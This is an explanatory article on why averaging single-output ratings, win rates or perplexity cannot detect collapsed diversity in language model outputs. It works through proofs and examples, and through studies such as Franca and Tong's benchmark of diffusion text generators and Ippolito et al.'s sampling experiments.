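# Why rating outputs one at a time cannot detect a loss of diversity in language models

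## Rating generated text and defining diversity

Human evaluation of generated text means asking people to judge what a language model writes. Researchers use these judgments to compare models, and developers use them to train models. A rater usually reads one answer at a time, or two side by side, which is a good way to catch errors, clumsy wording and nonsense. But the rater doesn't see what the model would have written if asked again, so a model with one good answer to a question can get the same ratings as a model with many.

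### Answers as draws from a distribution

A language model writes in small steps. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the software picks a token according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a complete answer. In the notation of Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, for a prompt x and an answer y that is d tokens long,

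p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_d | y₁, …, y_{d−1}, x).

Every prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, called the model's output distribution, and each person who types the prompt gets one draw from it. A single draw reveals very little about the rest. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, it repeatedly gave Valparaíso, Chile. Valparaíso is a fine answer, so someone who asked only once would have seen nothing wrong.

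Suppose a prompt has exactly ten good answers, and raters would give each of them 4.5 out of 5. If a thousand people each enter the prompt once, a varied model gives each answer about a hundred times, while a collapsed model gives everyone the same one. Each person gets an answer rated 4.5 from either model.

The likelihood of a text is the probability that the model assigns to it. Researchers usually report its logarithm, because multiplying the probabilities of many tokens gives a very small number. In the made-up example with ten good answers, the varied model assigns each one a likelihood of 0.1, while the collapsed model assigns 1 to one answer and 0 to the other nine.

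Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token in a test set, usually of human writing. Lower is better. If each of the ten answers were a single token and human writers used all ten equally often, the varied model would have a perplexity of 10, and the collapsed model would have an infinite perplexity because it gives nine of the answers zero probability. Perplexity therefore detects missing answers, but it is a poor guide to quality, as Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang pointed out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019). An otherwise perfect model that could not produce one of the test sentences would also have infinite perplexity, while a model that occasionally produced bad sentences would be penalized too little.

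Whoever runs a model can change its sampling temperature without retraining it. At temperature t, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, these become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at t = 0.5, and roughly 0.67 and 0.33 at t = 2. When t is close to zero, the software picks the most probable token essentially every time, so almost any model behaves like a collapsed one. An output distribution therefore depends on both the model and the sampling method. Raising the temperature is an imperfect way to restore diversity. In a Qwen model that Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined, much of the probability that left the top tokens went to tokens that made the text invalid, and comparatively little went to the rare good alternatives.

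### Rating formats

The simplest format is a score, often from 1 to 5. Hashimoto and colleagues showed sentences to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, asked them to rate how "typical" each one was on that scale, and averaged 20 workers' responses per sentence. Other studies ask about fluency, helpfulness or overall quality. The model's grade is the average score over a sample of its outputs. A pointwise rating is a score given to one output without reference to the model's other outputs.

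As in the Turing test, a judge can read a text and guess whether a person or a model wrote it. If people wrote half the texts and the model wrote the other half, a judge who is wrong half the time does no better than chance, and the model passes.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses this format with an LLM judge, a language model that replaces the human rater. On two news summarization datasets, win rates rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for versions with further training. The same training also reduced the diversity of the outputs. Analysts often convert the results of many comparisons among many models into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If model A's score is D points above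 model B's, the formula predicts that A will win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons. A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64% and a lead of 400 to about 91%.

Elo scores are assigned to whole models, but they are computed from judgments about individual answers. Adding raters doesn't change that. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human annotations on answers to open-ended questions, some as absolute ratings and some as pairwise preferences, with 25 people judging each example. That many judgments can show how much people disagree about an answer, but no number of them can show how often the model would give it.

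### Four things called diversity

Researchers use the one word for at least four properties of generated text:

- Variation across repeated answers to one prompt. This is what the collapsed model lacks, and plain "diversity" below means this.
- Variation across prompts: whether a model's answer to one question resembles its answers to others.
- Variation within one text, such as an essay that sets out several points of view.
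- Variation across models: whether a person who switches to a competitor's chatbot gets anything new.

Diversity among answers to the same prompt and diversity across prompts can change in opposite directions, which a single diversity score can hide. *ORPO* (2024) introduced a method of training models on human preferences and compared it with an older method, DPO, by measuring how similar the outputs were. The small model Phi-2, when trained with the new method, gave answers that were more alike for the same prompt and less alike across different prompts than when trained with DPO. One interpretation, which the paper favors, is that the model had become more specific to each instruction.

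Variation within a text can also rise while variation between texts falls. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts earlier studies by the kind of diversity each one measured. In one of those studies, alignment training made repeated answers to open-ended questions more alike, while each answer became longer and included more perspectives. This may be an improvement for someone who wants an overview, but it is a loss for someone who asks again to get a fresh idea.

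Jiang and colleagues measured repetition within models and similarity between models on the same 100 open-ended prompts. They drew 50 answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1.0 and scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one prompt was above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That gap somewhat overstates the repetition, because answers to the same prompt share a subject and would resemble each other whoever wrote them. The researchers warn that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. The comparison between models depends less on that baseline. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models produced 1,250 answers that fell into two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

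Neither property implies the other. If ten collapsed models each produced a different one of the ten good answers, the public as a whole would still see all ten. Ten varied models with identical distributions would each give a wide range of answers, but switching among them would add no variety.

### When diversity matters

For many questions, the collapsed model is the better product. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts into eight types and defines useful variation separately for each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variation there is error, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. Answers to a mathematics problem should always reach the same result, but they can use different methods. A request for a riddle or gift ideas allows almost any answer, though rewording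 the same riddle doesn't count as variety. Dhingra adds that sameness is also desirable for safety, since a model should refuse a dangerous request every time, however the user phrases it. In conversation, different users should get different responses, but each user wants a partner who stays consistent.

Open-ended queries are common. Jiang and colleagues filtered a set of real chatbot queries and were left with 26,070 that allow many good answers and 8,817 that don't. The three-to-one ratio is rough, because a model sorted the queries and the filter kept only short English ones. Creative writing accounted for 58% of the open-ended queries and brainstorming for 15%, with some queries in more than one category.

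A model's outputs can all be correct and still lack diversity. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Every proof was Euclid's, although mathematicians know of at least 200. They also asked for texts about well-known members of various professions, and in ten attempts the models gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. Euclid's proof is enough for a student who needs only one, but Kirsten and colleagues argue that the lack of diversity harms people who want alternatives and whole populations whose attention ends up on the same few examples.

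Lost variety does the most direct damage in simulated surveys. Some social scientists prompt models to answer questionnaires in place of people, and the spread of answers is part of what these surveys are meant to measure. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, cites earlier findings that simulated samples can match human averages while showing too little variance. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar work, including evidence that the simulations flatten or caricature social groups. Each simulated answer may be believable on its own, so the error only appears when someone compares the whole sample with a human one.

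### A measurement of 27 models

In September 2026, the University of Copenhagen publicized a study of narrow output in language models under the title *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) first posted the paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, in October 2025 and have since revised it. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 wordings for each topic, such as a request for an essay. A language model then broke the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million separate claims, and a second program grouped claims that meant the same thing.

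Wright and colleagues scored the results using Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology. It is the number of equally common claims that would produce the same spread as the observed mixture. For the ten-answer prompt, the varied model would score 10 and the collapsed model 1. As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to up to 40 top Google results for each topic. Web search averaged 3,110 and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, which makes search at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The press release describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but by the same averages GPT-5 is about 16% less varied.

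Diversity rose with newer releases in every model family except Qwen, and the largest increases were in Google's Gemma 3 and in GPT-5. Giving models web pages to draw on while answering also raised diversity substantially. Larger models, however, produced a narrower range of claims than smaller ones.

The study measures how much a model's claims vary when people phrase their questions differently. Multiplying 27 models by 155 topics, 200 wordings and two settings (with and without retrieved web pages) gives about 1.67 million, so the total implies one answer per wording in each setting. This is close to repeated sampling but not the same, because a model that gave a fixed reply to each wording could still do well if the replies differed enough. The search baseline also pools pages by many authors, which makes it the right comparison for what the public gets to read, but a demanding one for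 a single model. Even so, a rater faces the same basic difficulty as with the ten-answer prompt. A rater who reads one essay about the Berlin Wall can't tell that the other 199 make largely the same points.

### How researchers evaluated text in 2018

When Hashimoto and colleagues described this problem in 2019, they reviewed the 26 papers on generating text from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Six papers relied on human evaluation alone. Fourteen combined it with a separate measure of diversity, such as perplexity or a count of distinct word sequences. The other six used no human judgments.

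Hashimoto and colleagues found that papers reporting both human ratings and perplexity almost always took the two from different setups. Raters saw text from beam search, which looks for high-probability sentences and produces very little variety, while perplexity was computed from the model's full distribution, without any search. A reader would see good scores for quality and diversity and assume that one system had earned both, but researchers had to choose between quality and diversity each time they generated text. Counting distinct word sequences had a different flaw. Researchers pooled the outputs from all prompts before counting, so a model with a single memorized reply to each prompt could score high if the replies differed between prompts.

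## Why an average of single-output scores cannot register diversity

A short proof shows that averaging the ratings of single outputs misses a loss of diversity, even with thousands of careful raters.

### The highest average goes to a single answer

Fix a prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that a model gives the answer y. Write s(y) for the score that raters, on average, give to y when they read it by itself. The model's mean rating is the sum, over all possible answers, of probability times score:

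R(p) = Σ p(y) s(y).

Let s* be the highest score that any answer gets. Replacing every s(y) in the sum with s* cannot make the sum smaller, and because the probabilities add up to one, the new sum is s*. R(p) is therefore at most s* for any distribution. A collapsed model that always gives a top-scoring answer has a mean rating of s*. A varied model can match that rating if all its answers are top-scoring, but it can't exceed it.

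In the example with ten good answers, all rated 4.5, both models score 4.5. Now suppose raters like one of the ten a little more and give it 4.8. The varied model scores 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 4.53, while a model that always gives the favorite scores 4.8. The average score rises even though nine good answers have been lost, and even a tiny lead for the favorite is enough to cause this. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example for training, where maximizing the score leaves only the slightly preferred answer.

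A model that gives only one of the answers rated 4.5 would score slightly below the varied model's 4.53, but some collapsed model always scores at least as well as the varied one, because the mean rating is linear in p. If a website sends 30% of its users to model A and 70% to model B, the site's mean rating is 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves that linearity holds and a collapsed optimum exists for a model choosing a single token under a fixed score. The varied model is an equal mixture of ten collapsed models, one for each answer, so its rating is the average of their ten ratings, which can't exceed the highest of them.

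Evaluators normally average over many prompts, but a model can still get the top score with a single best answer to each prompt. With pass-or-fail scoring, the mean rating is the probability of an acceptable answer, and a model can reach 100% with one acceptable answer or with a thousand. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) concludes that training on such a score with a standard method improves only quality.

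### Win rates against fixed opponents

Pairwise comparisons look more promising, because the rater has two texts to compare. Let w(y, z) be the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer y to the opponent's answer z, and let q(z) be the probability that the opponent gives z. The model's win rate is

W(p, q) = Σ Σ p(y) q(z) w(y, z),

summed over all pairs of answers. As long as the opponent stays the same, each answer y has its own win rate against it, v(y) = Σ q(z) w(y, z). The model's win rate is then Σ p(y) v(y), which is the formula for a mean rating with v in place of s, and the same proof applies. If nine of the ten answers beat the opponent 60% of the time and the tenth beats it 70% of the time, the varied model wins 61% of its comparisons and a model that always gives the tenth answer wins 70%.

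The same holds for a fixed panel of opponents. Elo scores aren't linear in p, but when the opponents' scores and the number of comparisons are fixed, a model's Elo score rises with its total number of wins. The collapsed model with the most wins therefore also has the highest Elo score.

Variety can help a model when its opponent can change too. Suppose raters always prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, and choose at random with equal probability between identical answers. A model that always gives A beats one that always gives B, but loses every comparison with one that always gives C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so no opponent can be chosen to exploit it. The win rate is linear in p for a fixed q and linear in q for a fixed p, but it isn't linear in the two jointly.

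This protection depends on circular preferences. If one answer beats or ties with every other answer, a model that always gives it has a win rate of at least 50% against any other model. Comparing a model with a copy of itself doesn't test diversity either, because the win rate is 50% for every model.

### The human-or-machine test

Suppose human writers are equally likely to give each of the ten good answers, and half the texts a judge reads come from people and half from the model. Hashimoto and colleagues considered a judge who knows which answers people give but not which the model gives. The judge's most sensible policy is to guess "human" whenever the text is one of the ten.

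If a model copies the human distribution perfectly, every text the judge sees is one of the ten, so the judge always guesses "human" and is wrong about the half that the model wrote. If a model can return only one of the ten texts, every text the judge sees is still one of the ten. The judge therefore makes the same guesses with the same error rate, and the collapsed model passes too.

A judge who knew that the collapsed model always gives the same answer would do far better, guessing "machine" for that answer and "human" for the other nine. This judge would be wrong only about the human texts that gave the model's answer, which are a tenth of the human half, or 5% of all texts. The ordinary judge doesn't know what the model's other outputs are. Hashimoto and colleagues noted that showing judges several outputs at once could provide this information, but considered this expensive.

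Real judges are less consistent than the one in this example, and this can let a collapsed model pass as human more often than people do. Suppose judges take nine of the answers for human writing half the time, and the tenth 80% of the time. Human writers and the perfect model then both pass as human in 53% of cases, while a model that always gives the tenth answer passes in 80%. This can happen because the pass rate is also an average of single-output scores.

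### More raters, more samples and finer rubrics

Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of each s(y), and sampling more outputs gives a more precise estimate of R(p), but neither changes the true mean rating. When all ten answers have a rating of 4.5, both models have the same true mean rating, so estimating it more precisely cannot distinguish them.

Adding raters with more varied tastes does not solve the problem. Suppose the public divides into ten equal groups, each with a different favorite among the ten answers, and everyone gives their favorite a 5 and the rest a 4. Every answer then averages 4.1, and so do both models. But a person who asks the varied model ten times has a 65% chance of seeing their favorite at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while nine people in ten will never get theirs from the collapsed model. Averaging over the raters removes the disagreement that made variety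 valuable. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where standard updates over many different scoring functions often lead to average, unspecialized behavior. It proposes an objective that depends non-linearly on sets of outputs.

Replacing the mean with a median or the share of top marks doesn't solve the problem. If every rater would give all ten answers the same score, the two models receive identical scores, and no statistic computed from those scores can tell the models apart.

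A rubric might score clarity, accuracy and tone separately, but the average on each criterion is still linear in p, and so is any weighted total. In principle, a rubric could be fine enough to identify each answer, with questions such as "Is this the river metaphor?" The average of those yes-or-no marks is the probability of the river metaphor, so with one such question per answer, a researcher could recover the whole distribution and calculate its diversity. That calculation is not a weighted total, because it requires a nonlinear step such as squaring the probabilities before adding them up, which gives the probability that two outputs are the same. An ordinary quality rubric doesn't identify individual answers, so the distribution can't be recovered from its averages.

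### How many outputs a diversity measure needs

A classical result in statistics gives the minimum number of outputs that a measurement must combine. An unbiased estimator is a rule that turns n independent outputs into a number whose average over repeated samples equals the true quantity for every possible p. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, showed that when the list of possible answers is finite, such a rule exists if and only if the quantity is a polynomial of degree at most n in the probabilities. Such a polynomial is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of at most n probabilities.

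Suppose a rule assigns the number T(a, b) to an output a followed by an output b. That pair comes up with probability p(a)p(b), so the rule's average is the sum of p(a)p(b)T(a, b) over all pairs. With n outputs, each term contains a product of n probabilities, so every rule's average is a polynomial of degree at most n in those probabilities. Conversely, every such polynomial is the average of some rule. For example, p(a)p(b) is the average of a rule that returns 1 if the first output is a and the second is b, and 0 otherwise. Any product of at most n probabilities has a similar rule, and adding up these rules, each multiplied by a suitable constant, gives any polynomial of degree at most n. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a short modern proof for the case of two possible outcomes.

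When n = 1, the only polynomials are the sums Σ p(y) s(y), so any quantity that a single output can estimate without bias is a mean rating under some scoring rule s.

Collision probability, the chance that two independent outputs are the same, is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 0.1 for the varied model and 1 for the collapsed one. It is quadratic in the probabilities and can't be rewritten as a linear quantity. If ten collapsed models each give a different answer, each has a collision probability of 1, so a linear measure would also give their equal mixture 1 instead of 0.1. Estimating collision probability therefore requires at least two outputs. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed this quantity for populations sorted into groups, such as species, and estimated it by the share of pairs in the sample that match. If ten outputs contain one answer three times,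 two answers twice and three answers once, then 5 of the 45 pairs match, and the estimate is 0.11. Simpson excluded samples of size 0 or 1, which contain no pairs.

Two long answers rarely match word for word, so researchers group answers by meaning or score each pair for similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured the average similarity between two of a model's outputs, which is also a polynomial of degree two.

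Single-output scores can't detect diversity even if we allow a biased estimate. Suppose we pick one of the ten collapsed models at random and draw one output from it. Each of the ten answers is equally likely, just as with the varied model, so a single output carries no information about which kind of model produced it. Five outputs from the same model are almost always enough to tell, because a collapsed model gives five identical answers every time, while the varied model does so on average once in 10,000 tries.

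Such small samples are enough only because the example is extreme. A model with 10,000 equally likely answers to a prompt that allows billions would also be narrow, but 100 of its outputs would contain, on average, only about 0.5 matching pairs out of 4,950. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes a similar point about image models. A person can look at so few of the possible images that looking wouldn't reveal a model limited to a small fraction of the plausible ones.

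A pairwise comparison involves two texts, but only one comes from the model under test. Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022) proved in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* that adding more reference texts doesn't make up for this. If a penalty uses only one output from the model, its average can't be lowest only when the model's distribution equals the reference distribution. The average penalty is linear in the model's distribution p, so some collapsed model always does at least as well as a varied one.

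Computing the penalty takes only two model outputs and two reference texts. The penalty adds 1 if the outputs match each other, adds 1 if the reference texts match each other, and subtracts twice the share of model-reference pairs that match. On average, this equals the squared distance between the distributions of model outputs and reference texts. If people use the ten answers equally often, the average penalty is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 for the varied model and 1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 for the collapsed model. Model outputs match reference texts equally often in both cases, so the whole difference comes from comparing the model's outputs with each other.

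Even a score based on several outputs can favor collapse if its formula is poorly chosen. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the obvious formula, the squared distance between the observed answer shares and the reference shares, is biased toward models that vary too little. If a coin should land heads 10% of the time, the coin with the best expected score lands heads less often than that, about 5.6% of the time with ten tosses per test and never with one.

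Entropy, the average negative log-probability of a model's own outputs, is harder to estimate than collision probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for the collapsed model and log 10, or about 2.30, for the varied one. Entropy isn't a polynomial in the answers' probabilities, because the logarithm makes its slope grow without limit as a probability approaches zero, whereas a polynomial's slope stays bounded. Paninski (2003) used this in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* to prove that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists for any fixed number of draws.

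Entropy estimates can still be useful, because their bias shrinks as the sample grows. For ten equally likely answers and 100 outputs, inserting the observed shares into the entropy formula gives a result about 0.045 too low on average. But Paninski found that the usual corrections don't remove the bias when there are about as many possible answers as outputs, or more, which is the case for open-ended prompts.

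An unbiased estimate of entropy is possible if the sample size can vary. Montgomery-Smith and Schürmann (2014), in *Unbiased Estimators for Entropy and Class Number*, draw one output and then keep drawing until the same output comes up again. If that takes N further draws, their estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), or zero if N is 1. The estimate is unbiased, but the number of draws is unknown in advance, and a single run is too noisy to rely on. Frongillo and colleagues also obtained an unbiased estimate by choosing the sample size at random from a Poisson distribution.

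### Where the argument stops applying

The linearity proof assumes that an answer's score does not depend on what else the model produces. Some common practices seem to break this assumption, and a few of them do.

The spread of scores, such as their standard deviation, depends on more than one output, but it reflects only differences in quality. When all ten answers score 4.5, the spread is zero for both models. A model that alternates between only two answers, a good one scoring 4.5 and a terrible one scoring 1, has a standard deviation of 1.75. A developer who used the spread as a sign of diversity would prefer this model to the varied one.

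Even ratings of originality or surprise cannot register diversity, because raters compare each answer with what they expected or have read elsewhere, without seeing the model's other outputs. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave Valparaíso as its random city. That answer would probably score higher for originality than Paris, and it would get the same score every time, so a model that always answered "Valparaíso" could earn an excellent average.

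A rater who remembers earlier outputs is no longer rating pointwise. Suppose each rater reads two answers to the same prompt and takes a point off the second if it repeats the first. The collapsed model's average falls from 4.5 to 4.0, while the varied model's falls only to 4.45. The ratings then depend on collision probability. They also depend on how the evaluator assigns the answers, because the penalty disappears if the two answers go to different people. Relying on memory is therefore a haphazard way to have people judge several outputs together.

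### What perplexity catches and misses

Perplexity on human text avoids the linearity problem because the logarithm makes it non-linear in p. For a given collection of human texts, a model that matches the human distribution has the lowest expected perplexity.

Missing answers make perplexity infinite, and rare ones can also raise it a great deal. In the ten-answer example, where each answer is a single token, suppose a model gives one answer 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. Its mean rating is still 4.5, but its perplexity is about 64, compared with 10 for the varied model.

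Bad answers have much less effect on log-likelihood. Theis and colleagues considered a mixture that uses a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. The mixture assigns every text at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so the log-likelihood of a whole text falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61. They pointed out that the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands for small color images. In a 500-token text, 4.61 is less than 0.01 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.2, yet a rater would reject nearly everything the mixture wrote. If only 1% of the outputs were noise, a perplexity of 10 would rise only to 10.1, even for short texts.

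Theis and colleagues also replaced the noise with realistic images copied from the training data. By the same arithmetic, a language model can lose nearly all its diversity while its perplexity barely rises. Suppose a model gives one excellent 500-token essay 99% of the time and writes like a good, varied model the remaining 1%. Raters would score it highly, and its perplexity on human essays would be less than 1% higher than the good model's. Yet two of its outputs would be identical 98% of the time. With single-token answers, perplexity would rise from 10 to about 500, but in long texts the penalty is averaged over so many tokens that it almost vanishes. Good ratings and good perplexity don't guarantee variety, even when both are measured on the same model with the same sampling settings.

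Perplexity also no longer detects missing answers when it is computed on the model's own outputs. Researchers often compute it this way for diffusion language models, which refine many parts of a text at once and whose exact likelihoods are usually impractical to compute. A separate, fixed model scores each generated text by how predictable it is, and the average is called generative perplexity. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) showed that a generator gets the best possible score by always repeating the scoring model's most probable text. A perfect copy of the scoring model would score worse, because it would sometimes write less probable text.

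Researchers often also measure the variety of words within each text, but that is another single-output score. Franca and Tong built a generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages and produces the same string every time. It had a generative perplexity of 19.6, slightly better than the 20.7 of Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. It also scored higher on word variety than real web text, at 5.93 against 5.48.

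## Experiments where ratings and diversity came apart

A proof that single-output ratings can miss a loss of diversity does not show whether this happens with real models and judges. To find out, researchers have to measure quality and diversity on the same outputs. Franca and Tong measured both on the outputs of 12 trained text generators, in addition to building their fixed string of common tokens.

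### A repetitive generator with good ratings

Eleven of the generators were diffusion language models, and one was an ordinary model that generates text from left to right. Each generated 1,024 texts without a prompt, so diversity here means how much a model's texts differ when it isn't given a topic. For comparison, the researchers took 1,024 real texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

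Four LLM judges compared anonymous pairs of full-length texts, reading each pair in both orders. They could pick a winner or declare a tie by calling both texts good or both bad. Franca and Tong converted the results into Elo scores. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra declared a tie in 22% of comparisons, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano each in 58%, and MiniMax-M3 in 93%. Nemotron's scores therefore separate the generators best, while MiniMax's provide little information.

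The researchers measured diversity with Self-BLEU, the average overlap in short word sequences between pairs of texts from the same generator. It is 1 when all the texts are identical, and real web text scored 0.050. They also ranked the generators on six measures of agreement with real text, each of which compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones.

A generator called CoBit-M ranked third of the 12 generators when scored with Nemotron, just ahead of the left-to-right model, but last in agreement with real text. Its Self-BLEU was 0.545, about four times that of the next most repetitive generator. The researchers picked one of its texts at random to print, and a short extract contains the same three news headlines twice. A fragment of those headlines is also among the most common phrases in OpenWebText, so CoBit-M may overproduce boilerplate that many web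 pages share.

| Generator | Place with Nemotron | Place with people | Place in agreement with real text | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.051 |
| ELF-M | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.077 |
| CoBit-M | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.545 |
| Left-to-right model | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.047 |
| FMLM | 5 | 8 | 11 | 0.137 |
| MDLM | 9 | 11 | 4 | 0.044 |
| SEDD | 11 | 12 | 6 | 0.037 |

Nine people also compared pairs of texts. They read the first 35 words of each text and picked the more fluent and coherent one, or skipped the pair. Franca and Tong kept 300 of the 304 judgments. People and Nemotron ranked the same two generators highest, in opposite order, but people placed CoBit-M ninth.

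That disagreement is hard to interpret. Each generator took part in only 41 to 49 human comparisons, which leaves a sampling error of roughly 50 Elo points, about the same as the 52-point gap between CoBit-M and the left-to-right model in fifth place. People also read only the openings, while the LLM judges read whole texts. And each person saw CoBit-M about five times on average, so some may have started to recognize its stock phrases, in which case they were no longer rating each output on its own.

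Human raters liked ELF-M best of all, and even preferred it to real text by 73 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Yet it ranked only seventh in agreement with real text. One of the six measures helps explain why. Franca and Tong trained one compression program on real text and another on each generator's text, then measured how many extra bits each program needed for the other kind of text. The program trained on real text needed only 0.050 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's text, so that text looked realistic. The program trained on ELF-M's text needed 0.181 extra bits per byte for real text, because real text contained patterns that ELF-M rarely produced. For Plaid, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.085. However, the programs look back at most two and a half bytes, so they measure variety in spelling and short letter patterns and can't detect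 missing topics or ideas.

In the benchmark, ratings failed to detect a loss of diversity. The evidence for this is clear for Nemotron's ratings and more tentative for human ones. It is less certain that the judges rewarded repetition. Across the 12 generators, the published figures give a rank correlation with Self-BLEU of about 0.63 for Nemotron's scores and about 0.45 for human scores, so more repetitive generators tended to get better ratings. But outputs from generators such as SEDD and MDLM overlap even less than real text does, and the samples in the paper are full of invented names and broken sentences, which judges are right to mark down.

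### An automatic score that rewards collapse

Generative perplexity is like a pointwise rating, except that a fixed model scores the texts instead of a rater. Its logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token over a sample of texts, so the linearity proof applies to it.

Franca and Tong also split the score into two parts. If G is the generator's distribution and R is the scoring model's, then for texts that are L tokens long,

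L × log(generative perplexity) = H(G) + D(G‖R).

H(G) is the generator's entropy. D(G‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log G(x) − log R(x) over the generator's texts, which is zero when G and R match. Lower scores are better, so a generator can improve its score either by becoming more like the scoring model or by losing diversity.

Suppose the scoring model gives one of ten single-token answers a probability of 0.19 and the other nine 0.09 each. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has an entropy of about 2.27 and a divergence of zero, so its generative perplexity is about 9.6. A generator that always gives the most likely answer has an entropy of zero and a divergence of about 1.66, so its generative perplexity is about 5.3, a much better score even though it has no diversity.

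Trained models showed a similar pattern. CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of the 12, at 19.3. When it refined its texts over more steps, its generative perplexity improved, but its texts grew more alike and moved further from real text. A related model, ELF-B, also improved its score while moving away from real text, but its repetition was within each text. These comparisons are cleaner than those between different generators because only the number of steps changed. They show that generative perplexity can improve as diversity falls, rather than just staying the same.

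The fixed string is an extreme example of a good score without diversity. Among the trained generators, only CoBit-M had a better generative perplexity (lower is better). Strings with other cycle lengths scored far better, between 4.73 and 7.14, compared with 17.1 for real text. This is probably because the scoring model can predict each repetition after the list has appeared once.

The string got a good generative perplexity score, but most of the judges rated it poorly because it is gibberish. Nemotron gave it the lowest Elo score in the published comparison, and DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano also placed it below every trained generator. MiniMax, which rarely chose a winner, placed it above only one trained generator, the left-to-right model. The researchers didn't show it to people because its incoherence was obvious. The string is therefore evidence against generative perplexity, but not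 evidence that judges of quality would accept the same nonsense every time. For the 12 trained generators, where no one was trying to exploit the score, generative perplexity and Nemotron's ratings produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90.

One possible fix is to adjust generative perplexity for how much the token at each position varies from text to text. This removes the advantage of a fixed string. But Franca and Tong also built a sampler that writes 512 random tokens and then copies them, and it got a better adjusted score than any trained diffusion model. The adjustment treats each position separately, so it counts the copied half as new variation.

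### Fooling people with safer word choices

Researchers had met a related problem with ordinary language models years earlier. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) tested whether people and a classifier could recognize machine-generated text from OpenAI's GPT-2 when only the sampling method changed. Top-k sampling picks each token from the k most probable ones, here 40. Nucleus sampling picks from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 96%. The third method can pick any token.

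The classifier was a version of Google's BERT, fine-tuned on 250,000 machine-written texts per method and as many human-written ones. The human raters were university students who had practiced on ten examples. Workers on Mechanical Turk had done no better than chance. Both the students and the classifier judged 192-token passages. People had written about half of the passages, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

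| Sampling method | Correct guesses by people | Correct guesses by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 most probable tokens | 64% | 88% |
| Tokens covering 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| Any token | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people to recognize as machine-written and the easiest for the classifier. Top-k sampling leaves out improbable words, so it avoids the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice in machine text, but it also uses common words too often. At the first step, about 80% of its probability went to 500 tokens, while the other methods and human writers needed at least 1,100 to reach the same share. A student reading a single passage could not detect this, but the classifier had learned from a very large sample which words the machine overused.

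In this test, people judged the narrower method's text to be human more often. Part of that advantage was deserved, because the text contained fewer mistakes. Nucleus sampling is narrower than allowing any token, yet people identified its text as machine-written slightly more often. With only 50 machine passages per method, that difference could be chance. Hashimoto and colleagues had also reported in 2019, using their combined score HUSE, that lower sampling temperatures could raise human ratings while reducing diversity.

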